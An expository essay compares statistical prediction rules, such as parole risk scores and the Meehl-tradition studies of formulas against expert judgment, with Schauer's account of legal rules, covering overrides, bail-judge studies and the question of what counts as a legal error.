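# Statistical Prediction Rules and Legal Rules: How Far the Comparison Holds

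## What are statistical prediction rules and legal rules, and why compare them?

A parole board uses a statistical prediction rule when it estimates a prisoner's risk by adding up points for a few facts in the file. A law that forbids anyone under sixteen to drive is a legal rule. Both kinds of rule fix in advance which facts count, and whoever applies them ignores the rest. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested prediction rules against expert judgment, and the rules have mostly done as well or better. This record may also be a reason to follow a legal rule even when it seems to give the wrong answer in a particular case. How strong a reason it is depends on how much the two kinds of rule have in common.

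### Prediction rules and clinical judgment

The parole score is a real one, called the "salient factor score," used by the federal parole authorities in the United States. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2002), a set of amendments to the scoring manual, describes it as an "actuarial device" for evaluating a prisoner's risk of violating parole. The score has six items, including prior convictions, prior commitments to an institution for more than thirty days, and age at the time of the current offense. The total runs from 0 to 10, and a higher total means a lower risk. On the age item, prisoners with three or fewer prior commitments receive three points if they were 26 or older, two if they were 22 to 25, and one if they were 20 or 21. Those 19 or younger receive none, whatever their record. The manual also specifies how to count prior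 convictions, so two clerks with the same file should arrive at the same score. For example, two burglaries followed by a single arrest count as one prior conviction, but they count as two if there was an arrest between them.

A statistical prediction rule, then, is a fixed formula that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction, and its makers have built it from past outcomes or checked it against them. The philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, give the standard form:

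P = w1c1 + w2c2 + w3c3 + w4c4

Each c is a cue, a recorded fact expressed as a number, and each w is a weight that determines how much its cue raises or lowers the prediction. The prediction, P, is the sum of each cue multiplied by its weight. Bishop and Trout's example is a formula that predicts the price of mature red Bordeaux. Its cues include the age of the vintage and measures of the region's climate. The weights are the numbers that make P best fit the recorded prices of a large set of wines. The model accounts for 83% of the variance in auction prices.

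A linear model with weights of that sort is "proper" in the terminology of the psychologist Robyn Dawes, meaning that its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome of interest (*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, 1979). An improper model gets its weights some other way. The simplest kind puts the cues on a common scale and weights them equally. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a plainer method from an early parole study. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees and a list of 21 factors, such as the nature of the crime and the number of previous offenses. For each parolee, he counted the factors that experts considered favorable or unfavorable.

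A statistical prediction rule needs a criterion: a later, observable outcome that researchers check its predictions against. For a parole score, the criterion is whether the released prisoner violates parole.

The alternative to a statistical prediction rule is clinical judgment, in which an expert informally combines the facts of a case into a prediction. Grove and Meehl describe it as an "in the head" conclusion that a human judge reaches "(somehow)". The term comes from psychology and psychiatry, but it also covers the judgments of parole boards and admissions committees. The two methods can use the same sources of information but combine the information differently. For example, a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock had 30 variables, including psychiatrists' interpretive ratings of the patient's character. The psychiatrists supplied these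 ratings, but the prediction came from adding up the variables. So someone can prefer the formula and still value what experts notice.

An override occurs when a decision-maker rejects the formula's prediction in a particular case. The Department of Justice parole regulations in the 2008 edition of the federal code provide that, where circumstances warrant, "clinical evaluation of risk may override this predictive aid".

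Those regulations also show that a legal text can combine a prediction rule with prescriptions that require more than prediction. The score yields a prognosis. A separate set of guidelines combines the prognosis with the severity of the offense to give a customary range of time to serve before release, and the Commission may go above or below that range. Before it grants parole, the Commission must also find that release would not make light of the offense or promote disrespect for the law. That finding cannot be determined from a count of prior convictions, because it does not concern what the prisoner will do.

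### Legal rules as entrenched generalizations

A legal rule is a general prescription that a legal authority has issued or accepted and that attaches a legal result to stated facts. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's account of such rules, in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), best suits a comparison with statistical prediction rules because he starts from generalization, as statisticians do.

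A command can concern a single event, but a rule always covers a class of events, which its factual condition defines. The minimum driving age, for example, covers people under sixteen. The rule's background justification, the purpose for which it exists, is that only responsible drivers should drive. Age is an imperfect proxy for responsibility. The rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases its justification does not, because it bars some fifteen-year-olds who would drive with great care. It is also under-inclusive, because it does not bar people of seventeen or forty who drive recklessly. Schauer compares rules to everyday descriptive statements such as "Swiss cheese has holes", which are mostly true but have exceptions. He adds that even a rule that fits its justification perfectly today may produce a bad result tomorrow, in circumstances its makers could not have imagined.

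He does not think any of this makes a rule defective. Judith Wagner DeCew explains in her review of his book *Playing by the Rules* that a counter-instance only raises the question of whether to keep the generalization or revise it. Whether a generalization is a rule depends on how people answer that question when a case fits it badly.

On Schauer's account, a generalization is a rule only if it is entrenched, meaning that it remains a reason for a decision even when following it does not serve its background justification. A licensing official might treat a minimum age of sixteen as a rule of thumb. It saves her time with ordinary applicants, but she licenses a plainly responsible fifteen-year-old and refuses a reckless seventeen-year-old because following the age limit in those cases would not serve its purpose. Schauer calls a generalization used this way transparent, because it gives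 her no reason of its own to decide either way. A second official refuses the fifteen-year-old because he is fifteen, even though she may agree that he would drive well. For her, the age limit is entrenched. A rule is therefore a kind of status that wording alone does not settle, since the same sentence about sixteen-year-olds can be a rule in one office and a rule of thumb in another.

Schauer takes an example from the United States Constitution, which bars anyone under thirty from being a senator, presumably because the framers wanted mature senators. If Congress decided that thirty-five now served that purpose better and acted on that view, he writes, the response would be that Congress had simply done something wrong. Congress has to obey the number and may not treat it as a summary of experience to be updated. He also cites *United States v. Locke*, in which a clumsily drafted statute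 required a filing "before December 31". The claimants filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal deadline.

Rules can be entrenched to different degrees. In Schauer's description of American law, most rules have presumptive force. A judge reaches the result the rule indicates unless there is a very strong reason not to. Schauer distinguishes this from the less strict "rule-sensitive particularism", in which a judge decides each case on all the relevant reasons and counts the value of having a rule as one of them. That judge can conclude that the rule has no value in a particular case, whereas a presumptive rule keeps some weight in every case it covers, even when the reasons for giving it weight do not apply.

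### The argument from analogy

Anyone who has argued with an official about a rule will recognize a complaint from the prediction literature. Bishop and Trout observe that people who resist formulas usually concede the long run. They admit that the formula will be right more often than the expert, and deny only that one should believe it about this patient or this applicant. The parent of a careful fifteen-year-old is in much the same position, with no quarrel about the driving age in general. If the complaint is a poor one against formulas, perhaps it is a poor one against legal rules. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

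1. When a formula and an expert predict from the same facts, the formula is at least as accurate as the expert and often more so.
2. Experts who are free to override the formula tend to lose accuracy, because they see more exceptions than there are.
3. Legal rules are imperfect generalizations too, and a person who departs from one because its result looks wrong is doing what the overriding expert does.
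4. So people should follow legal rules even when these look wrong to them in the case at hand.

Steps 1 and 2 are findings about forecasts of things like parole violations, grades and diagnoses. Grove and Meehl's survey of 136 studies is the main support for step 1. Law first appears in step 3, and the whole analogy depends on that step.

The conclusion in step 4 should be read as allowing exceptions, since no one recommends following even formulas in every case. Bishop and Trout accept that an expert who knows of a rare and decisive fact outside the formula, such as a broken leg, should sometimes set the prediction aside, but "only in very unusual circumstances". Applied to law, the same advice would recommend something close to the strong presumption that Schauer describes, with room for a departure (a decision not to apply a rule to a case that its terms cover) when the reason is strong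 enough.

### Schauer's challenge to the critics of rules

Schauer argued for a similar analogy in *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, a draft chapter on whether a court may hold a bus company liable on statistics alone. He uses that problem to make a point about rules in general.

People call rules sub-optimal, and Schauer agrees in *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) that strictly applying a rule must produce some poor results. They are poor compared with the results of accurately applying the rule's background justification. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to keep it quiet. The ban excludes bicycles and electric cars, which make little noise, but allows loud radios and musical instruments. An attendant who judged every object by its noise would avoid both mistakes, provided that the attendant judged noise correctly. Critics of rules tend to leave this condition unstated. Schauer replies that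 such accuracy "often does not exist", especially where there is reason to expect bias or error in the person judging.

Suppose a hundred objects arrive at the park gate and the vehicle ban sorts ten of them wrongly. An infallible attendant would make ten fewer mistakes than the ban, while an attendant who misjudges fifteen would make five more. So nobody can tell whether the ban is worse than individual judgment by looking only at the ban's mistakes.

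Schauer draws his evidence that individual judgment goes wrong from research on eyewitnesses, whose expectations and prejudices affect what they see, and from a well-known problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a certain town, 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue. A taxi runs a car off the road at night, and a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that it was blue. Most people conclude that the taxi was probably blue, but it was more likely green. In a hundred such accidents, with the colors in proportion to the taxis in town, the witness would correctly report blue for 12 of the 15 blue taxis and wrongly report blue for 17 of the 85 green ones. So 17 of the 29 reports of a blue taxi would be false, which makes the probability that the taxi was green 0.59. Someone who relies only on the witness's direct observation does worse here than someone who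 also considers the proportion of green and blue taxis in the town.

Schauer's second argument, which does not depend on how often people err, is that judgments that seem wholly individual also rest on generalizations. If a blind passenger testifies that the vehicle that came too close was a bus, because he heard it, a court would treat this as direct evidence. But the passenger is inferring from past experience that sounds of this kind mostly come from buses. Schauer holds that sight works in the same way, although sighted people seldom notice. Courts also deliberately exclude many facts about the individual case. A plaintiff may not tell the jury how badly she needs the money or how easily the defendant could pay, because a general rule of evidence excludes these facts even when they might serve justice in her case. The supposed choice between generalizing and looking at the case itself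 is therefore mostly a choice between more and less general ways of deciding.

This removes one objection to rules, but it does not show that any particular rule does better than the people who apply it. Schauer writes only that the rule "could very well" produce fewer errors if there is reason to think the officers would make many. He also grants that people may think individual treatment is morally required even where it is the less reliable method.

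### What the argument has to assume

The analogy needs more support than Schauer gives it there to get from his observation to a general policy of deference. Deference here means following a rule even when one's own judgment of the case points the other way.

The comparison first requires that, across many cases, people who stick to a legal rule reach fewer wrong results than they would if they departed from it whenever they thought it was mistaken. This assumes we can tell which results are wrong. A parole board can wait and see who violates parole, but for a driving age or a filing deadline, someone has to specify what outcome would show that a result was wrong.

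The analogy also assumes that a legal rule, like the salient factor score, is meant to produce the right result more often than unaided judgment would. The score exists to forecast parole violations, and there would be little reason to keep it if its forecasts were poor. If a legal rule also serves other purposes, such as letting people know their legal position, then its accuracy might be only part of the case for following it. There might even be reason to follow it when the person applying it would make more accurate decisions without it.

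The argument also implies a position on who may judge exceptions. The parole regulations allow the Commission to override the score, so the only open question there is whether it does so well. Schauer gives the example of a police officer who has authority to ticket drivers who exceed fifty-five miles an hour, and no others. She may determine how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or when a speeding driver should go free. If she lets a driver off because the road was empty and the driver skilled, she may be right on both counts. Under the analogy, she runs the same risk as an expert who overrides a prediction rule, that of seeing an exception where there is none. But Schauer regards rules largely as devices for allocating power, and on that view it also matters whether the decision was hers to make.

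## What has the research on statistical prediction shown?

The claim that a formula predicts at least as well as an expert became a lasting controversy in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether a count of past cases told them anything about an individual patient. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) sets out the two sides. Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, the pattern of his own life determines whether he will. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered arguments of this kind in 1952 by pointing out that if every patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is as useless as a statistician's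 table. Recht places Meehl between the two, but nearer to Hill.

### Meehl's conditions

Meehl narrowed the dispute to whether an expert or a formula is right more often when both predict the same outcomes from the same data, a question researchers could answer from records. He considered only predictions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will commit a crime if released. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The data could include interviews and clinical impressions, as long as someone had recorded them in a form the formula could use. He judged each method by its average success over many cases, so a brilliant diagnosis counted for no more than any other correct one.

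Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, recall another ground rule from the 1954 book, that researchers should test a formula on new cases before they compare it with an expert. A formula fitted to one group of people will partly reflect chance features of that group. The test is unnecessary if the original sample was very large or the researchers did not fit the weights to data.

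Recht also distinguishes mechanical rules from actuarial rules. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step procedure that turns data into a decision. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule that relies on how often things happened in the past. His example of a mechanical rule that is not actuarial is a fixed threshold of income and expenses that determines who qualifies for a tax credit. The threshold sorts taxpayers without forecasting anything about them, whereas Meehl's question was about forecasts.

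### The comparative studies

Burgess's parole study of 1928 is the earliest comparison of statistical prediction with expert judgment that Grove and Meehl know of. Burgess tallied the factors in each man's favor. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least sixteen favorable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. Two prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Of the men they expected to keep to their parole, 85% did so for the first psychiatrist and 80% for the second. Of the men they expected to violate it, 30% and 51% did. With ten favorable factors as the dividing line, the tally was right in 86% of its predictions of success and 51% of its predictions of violation.

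Accounts of this study differ. Recht writes of 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl count 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists, and they trace the figure of 1,000 to an error in Meehl's book, since each of three prisons had supplied 1,000 cases. They also report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Either way, the tally's lead over the better psychiatrist was small on some measures. But the tally produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, and forecasters look more accurate when they can skip the hard cases.

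Later studies often gave the expert more information. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the high school record. The counselors had both of these, plus further test scores, an eight-page form on the student's background, and an interview. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. The electroshock scale of 1941 outperformed the psychiatric staff by a much wider margin, identifying 90% of the patients who went into remission, against the staff's 52%, and 85% of those who did not improve, against 49%. Grove and Meehl suspect that the comparison favored the psychiatrists, because the staff judged both the prognosis and the eventual result at their meetings.

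Meehl had about 20 such studies in 1954. For their 1996 review, Grove and Meehl found 136, with 617 separate comparisons. They included studies of health or human behavior published in English since the 1920s, and excluded any in which the two methods made predictions about different people or the formula used information the expert lacked. They allowed the expert to have information the formula lacked, and in most of the studies the expert had everything the formula had and more.

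A difference in accuracy counted as a win only if it was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By this standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the expert won in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. Recht's percentages for that analysis imply 63 wins for the formula and 65 ties.

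Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners. They found 67 studies spanning 56 years and drew from them 92 effect sizes (standardized measures of the gap between practitioners' judgment and a formula). Across the 48 effect sizes from the most rigorous studies, using the formula improved accuracy by 13%. Recht reports how these 48 divide, in percentages.

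| Review | What it counts | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl, 1996 | 136 studies | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Full analysis of the same studies, 2000, in Recht's summary | 136 studies | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006, in Recht's summary | 48 effect sizes | 52% | 38% | 10% |

A large share of these studies ended in ties. Grove and Meehl would count those in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. That is a sensible way for a clinic to choose a method, but it does not show that the experts in those studies judged badly. The stronger evidence against experts is that they beat the formula in only eight studies, which had nothing obvious in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find fields in which clinicians do better. Neither training nor experience made much difference to how experts fared against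 the formula.

In the medical exceptions that Dawes and colleagues discuss, the doctor usually had more information than the formula. In a 1989 study, a specialist who had examined the patients in intensive care predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgments about which patients would survive to leave the hospital. In diagnosis, doctors and formulas may seem to differ in skill when they actually use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor with a lower threshold will catch more disease but also alarm more healthy people. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* attributes most differences between doctors and formulas to such thresholds, so which method is better depends on how harmful each type of mistake is.

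A formula can also predict better than people do when both predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania, where interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and about a quarter of those released failed within a year. The ratings were almost unrelated to the results. Their highest correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts from the record reached 0.22, which is clearly better but still a weak guide to what any one prisoner will do.

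### The broken leg and the count of exceptions

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when an expert should overrule the formula. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so an actuarial table predicts that he will go this Friday. A clinician who knows that Glotz has a broken leg, which the table doesn't account for, will put the chance near zero.

Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things and that the statistical methods of his day did not. But he saw no reason to exempt the expert's exceptions from counting. Each time an expert says a case is different, someone can record the claim, check the outcome, and count how often the expert was right. Meehl ended the book by saying that "always the actuary will have the final word," since even a clinician's feeling of being surer than usual matters only if he has been right in the past when he felt that way.

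Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an expert overrides it in 200 of them. With two possible answers, to override is to give the opposite answer, so the expert is right exactly where the formula was wrong. If he is right in 90 of the 200, he has corrected 90 errors and spoiled 110 correct predictions, and the total falls to 780. If he is right in 120, he has corrected 120 and spoiled 80, and the total rises to 840. For a formula with F correct predictions and an expert who makes k overrides, r of them right, the new total is

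F + 2r − k

Overriding therefore helps whenever the expert is right in more than half of his overrides, even if the formula's overall success rate is higher than his. If a formula is right 80% of the time overall and an expert is right in 60% of his overrides, the overrides still increase the number of correct predictions, because the formula was right in only 40% of those cases.

The formula's overall error rate determines how hard it is for an expert to be right in half of his overrides, the share he needs to break even. This formula makes only 200 errors in 1,000 cases. An expert who overrode it in 200 cases chosen at random would correct about 40 errors and introduce about 160, reducing the number of correct predictions from 800 to about 680. To break even, he has to find errors at two and a half times the rate at which they occur.

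The same method can separate good grounds for an exception from bad ones. Suppose the expert with 90 correct overrides based 30 of his 200 overrides on a plain physical fact, like the broken leg, and was right in 27 of those. He based the other 170 on his impression of the person and was right in 63. An employer who allowed only the first kind of override would get 824 correct predictions, more than either the formula alone or the unrestricted expert. Meehl's answer therefore allows exceptions, provided that someone observes and records the outcomes.

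Dawes once ran a test of this sort on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the committee considered and rejected, and none of those it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he quietly passed on any applicant below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength, so these strengths were less unusual than they looked in a single file. Dawes did not learn how the rejected applicants would have performed, though, so his test shows only that the committee did not find their strengths decisive.

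### Overrides in practice

Bishop and Trout write that experts with the power to override "inevitably" see too many broken legs. The early evidence comes from a handful of experiments. Lewis Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in personality-test profiles, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test using baseball. They told participants that when the candidates for Most Valuable Player were non-pitchers, the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Participants who knew a lot about baseball made more mistakes than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups scored lower than they would have by always using the rule. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have studied only a few contexts, which is a reason to doubt the word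 "inevitably".

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied real decisions by bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. The judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain, which they may override for any reason. Bail suits Meehl's question unusually well because the law in the city they studied lets judges consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest.

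A strict judge will see less misconduct among the defendants she releases than a lenient judge will, even if she is no better at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would follow if the 80% with the lowest risk scores were released instead.

The second difficulty is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done. To address this, the researchers used the court's rotating schedule, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random. Defendants whose scores fall in the same range are therefore similar, on average, from one judge to the next. If a judge releases nearly everyone in that range, the misconduct rate among those she releases is close to the rate for the whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers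 extended the trend across judges to estimate the rate if judges released everyone.

A 2023 working paper by Angelova and colleagues covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. Their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to override it. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. The version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90% and 10% figures.

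The better and worse judges overrode the score about equally often and used the facts it was based on similarly. They differed in how they used the information that the score left out. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. In a survey, the worse judges attached more importance to race and other demographic facts, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. So some people do find facts outside the score that justify overriding it, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which judges do.

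Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and patients' measurable responses did not justify most departures from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat. However, doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they are better informed.

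Overrides appear to have worked better in parole supervision in Georgia. Officers there receive a recommended level of supervision for each parolee, based on a score from 1 to 10, and may choose a stricter or looser level. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 cases near the cutoffs between recommended levels. Within three years, police had rearrested 62% of parolees whose officers followed the recommendation, 55% of those supervised more strictly, and 63% of those supervised less strictly. Using the random assignment of officers, they conclude that stricter overrides reduced recidivism and looser ones made no significant difference.

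But the level of supervision, which is meant to match a parolee's risk of reoffending, can also change that risk. If close supervision reduces reoffending among parolees in general, a stricter override will lower recidivism even when the officer chose the parolee badly. To show that the officers had noticed something the score missed, we would need evidence that strict supervision helped the people they chose more than it would have helped others with the same score. The finding is useful to an agency with places to fill in its supervision program, but it is much weaker evidence of predictive skill than the bail study.

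People also follow formulas for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Chouldechova (2022) found that when a child-maltreatment hotline adopted a risk tool, the staff's decisions moved closer to its assessments. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, and McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that this happened even where the predictions of risk had not changed. Albright suggests that judges may feel less exposed to blame for a mistake when the algorithm recommended the same decision. A low rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence that people have learned to trust the formula's predictions.

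### Expert information in a mechanical rule

The better bail judges had useful information that the score lacked. One could let them override the score or add their information to it. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) argues for adding the information and traces the idea to a neglected part of Meehl's book. Dana and Thomas think clinicians supply information that no table of frequencies can replace, but that a mechanical rule should combine it and determine the final decision.

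They tested each half of this claim. In one study, they built prediction models only from clinicians' speculations, and these performed well against models that statisticians had fitted to data. In the other, judges made several small judgments and an overall prediction. Adding up the small judgments by formula gave more accurate results than the overall prediction. The judges evidently had useful information but lost some of it when they combined their judgments in their heads.

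Hillel Einhorn had found the same pattern in 1972 among pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of nine features had modest success in predicting survival. Dawes and colleagues conclude that an expert who thinks the formula has missed something should propose a new variable, so that researchers can test whether it predicts anything. In Professor Glotz's case, the form would include a line for anything that keeps him at home.

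The remedy works best for facts that recur. If a fact appears only once in 10,000 cases, there are too few outcomes to estimate its weight, and the broken leg is meant as an example of such a rare fact. When one comes up, someone still has to decide whether to set the formula aside.

### Why an average score favors the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's conditions nearly guarantee the formulas' success, using a derivation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. He therefore doubts that their success should have surprised anyone.

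A forecaster has recorded data about each of N people and makes a prediction p for each one. Each person's outcome y is 1 if the event later happens and 0 if it does not. A penalty S(p, y), agreed in advance, measures how far the prediction missed. The forecaster's score is the average penalty over all N people, and a lower score is better.

Now sort the people into groups whose recorded data are identical. Under Meehl's conditions a forecaster may use only these data, so everyone in a group receives the same prediction. Suppose a group has n members and the event happens to a fraction q of them. Its average penalty is

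q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The first term covers the members to whom the event happened, and the second covers the rest. The forecaster's total score is the sum of these group averages, each weighted by the group's share of the population, n/N. A prediction for one group doesn't affect another group's average, so the forecaster gets the best total by choosing the best p for each group separately. The only fact about the members in the expression is q, the rate at which the event happened among people with the same data.

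A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared distance between prediction and outcome, (p − y)². With it, the group's average penalty works out to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term. The first term is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's own rate. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will violate parole. The best forecast is 30% for each. If the forecaster has to answer yes or no and the penalty is the number of errors, the best answer is "no" for all 100, which is right 70 times. An expert who picks out 30 likely violators without knowing anything that distinguishes them from the others can expect to be right on 9 of those 30 and 49 of the other 70, or 58 in all.

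Forecasters do not know q beforehand, so they usually estimate it using the rate among similar people in the past. This works well as long as the future resembles the past. Recht observes that when it does not, the clinician's experience is no better a guide than the table.

He describes the contest as rigged because the choice of a measure already determines the best method, a general phenomenon he calls "metrical determinism." Once both sides agree to use the same data and to score predictions by their average, the best possible predictions are group rates, and finding group rates is a statistical task.

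The derivation makes Meehl's result somewhat less mysterious, but "rigged" overstates how much of the result it explains. It applies to the best rule that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Burgess's unweighted tally was not such a rule, and no theorem guarantees that so crude a method will do as well as a psychiatrist. The psychiatrist was not bound to do worse than the best formula either, since an expert who had a good sense of the rates and applied them consistently would have tied with it. Researchers had to compare real experts with real formulas to find out how they perform.

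The theorem also assumes that both sides have the same data, but in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the expert had more. Extra facts let a forecaster divide the groups more finely, which can only improve the best attainable score. The experts in those studies therefore had a mathematical advantage, yet they still seldom won. This is an empirical finding about how people use information, and the evidence could have come out the other way, as it did for a tenth of the bail judges.

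Recht warns that a formula in use loses accuracy as populations change unless someone updates it. He notes that medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues had answered an earlier form of this objection. They argued that people can revise a formula as outcomes come in, while clinicians rarely receive systematic feedback on their predictions. This answer holds only for institutions that actually revise their formulas.

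His deeper reservation is about the average itself. He concedes that it is hard to see how to compare two decision-makers except by their whole body of work. But a doctor or a trial judge may care about benefits that the agreed measure leaves out, and the person whose case is being decided cares more about that case than about the average. Meehl's result still holds for prediction wherever people can agree on what to measure, and the bail study could use it because the law had given judges a single, observable aim. At sentencing, as Angelova and colleagues point out, judges may pursue several aims, and a risk score often covers only some of them. A judge who departs from the score there may have predicted badly, or may have been pursuing an aim the score does not measure.

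## What counts as an error of a legal rule?

If a parole score predicts that a prisoner will complete parole and he then violates it, the prediction was wrong, whatever anyone thinks of parole. But no later event shows whether a licensing office was right to refuse a driver's license to a careful fifteen-year-old. Two people who know every fact of the case can still disagree.

### Mistakes of fact

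One kind of legal error does resemble a wrong forecast. Schauer's police officer, who enforces a limit of fifty-five miles an hour, has to find out how fast each car was going. If her radar gun shows sixty for a car that was doing fifty, she will misapply the rule and ticket a driver who obeyed it. A better radar gun would prevent this mistake, which has nothing to do with whether fifty-five is a sensible limit.

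Now suppose the gun is accurate and a skilled driver really was doing sixty, at noon on a dry and empty road. The officer who tickets him has applied the rule correctly, so anyone who objects to the ticket must think the rule has misfired, meaning that it gave a bad result when correctly applied. A better radar gun would not help, because nobody disputes the speed.

The research on prediction bears most directly on mistakes of fact. Whether officers judge speed better by eye or by radar is the sort of question Meehl asked about clinicians, and both answers can be compared with the true speed. We can sometimes know the error rate even if we can't discover which decisions were wrong. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* discusses a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid. If the organizers sued every spectator for sneaking in and won every case,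 501 verdicts would be right and 499 wrong, because each spectator either paid or did not, even if nobody could tell who had.

Values matter even here, because some mistakes are worse than others. Schauer recalls Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes a wrongful conviction ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. In an ordinary civil case, where wrongly refusing damages seems about as bad as wrongly awarding them, the threshold is one half. The two courts differ only over how bad each mistake is, whereas people who argue about a misfire disagree about whether there has been a mistake at all.

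### Three yardsticks for a result

The ban on vehicles in the park is a famous example in legal philosophy. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces it to a 1958 debate between H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller. Hart held that such a rule has a core of clear cases, like ordinary cars, and a fringe of doubtful ones, like roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied with the example of patriots who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. He thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without first asking what the rule was for.

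Schauer answers that Fuller's example works only because a truck is plainly a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, no one would have been puzzled. Readers evidently know what the words cover before they decide what the rule is for, which is how they notice that the words and the purpose conflict. In another of Fuller's examples, which Schauer prefers, a railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger is clearly asleep, but he is not someone the station wanted to keep out.

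Schauer further separates the purpose of a particular rule from broader considerations such as justice, efficiency and wise policy. That leaves at least three yardsticks for a legal result:

- the rule's terms, by which a result is right if it follows from what the words cover;
- the rule's background justification, by which a result is right if it serves the purpose for which the rule exists;
- what would be best all things considered, with the rule's purpose as only one of the things to consider.

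Suppose the park bans vehicles to keep it quiet, as in Schauer's version of the example. An attendant at the gate turns away a silent electric car and then an ambulance with its siren on.

| Yardstick | Turning away the silent electric car | Turning away the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's terms | Right: it is a vehicle | Right: it is a vehicle |
| Background justification (quiet) | Error: it makes no noise | Right: the siren is loud |
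| All things considered | Error, unless there is another good reason to keep it out | Error: someone's life may depend on it |

The attendant has made no errors by the rule's terms, one by its purpose, and probably two all things considered. Looking to the rule's purpose would not prevent the bad result with the ambulance, because turning it away serves that purpose perfectly. A town that foresaw this could exempt emergency vehicles, and turning the ambulance away would then be an error by the rule's terms as well.

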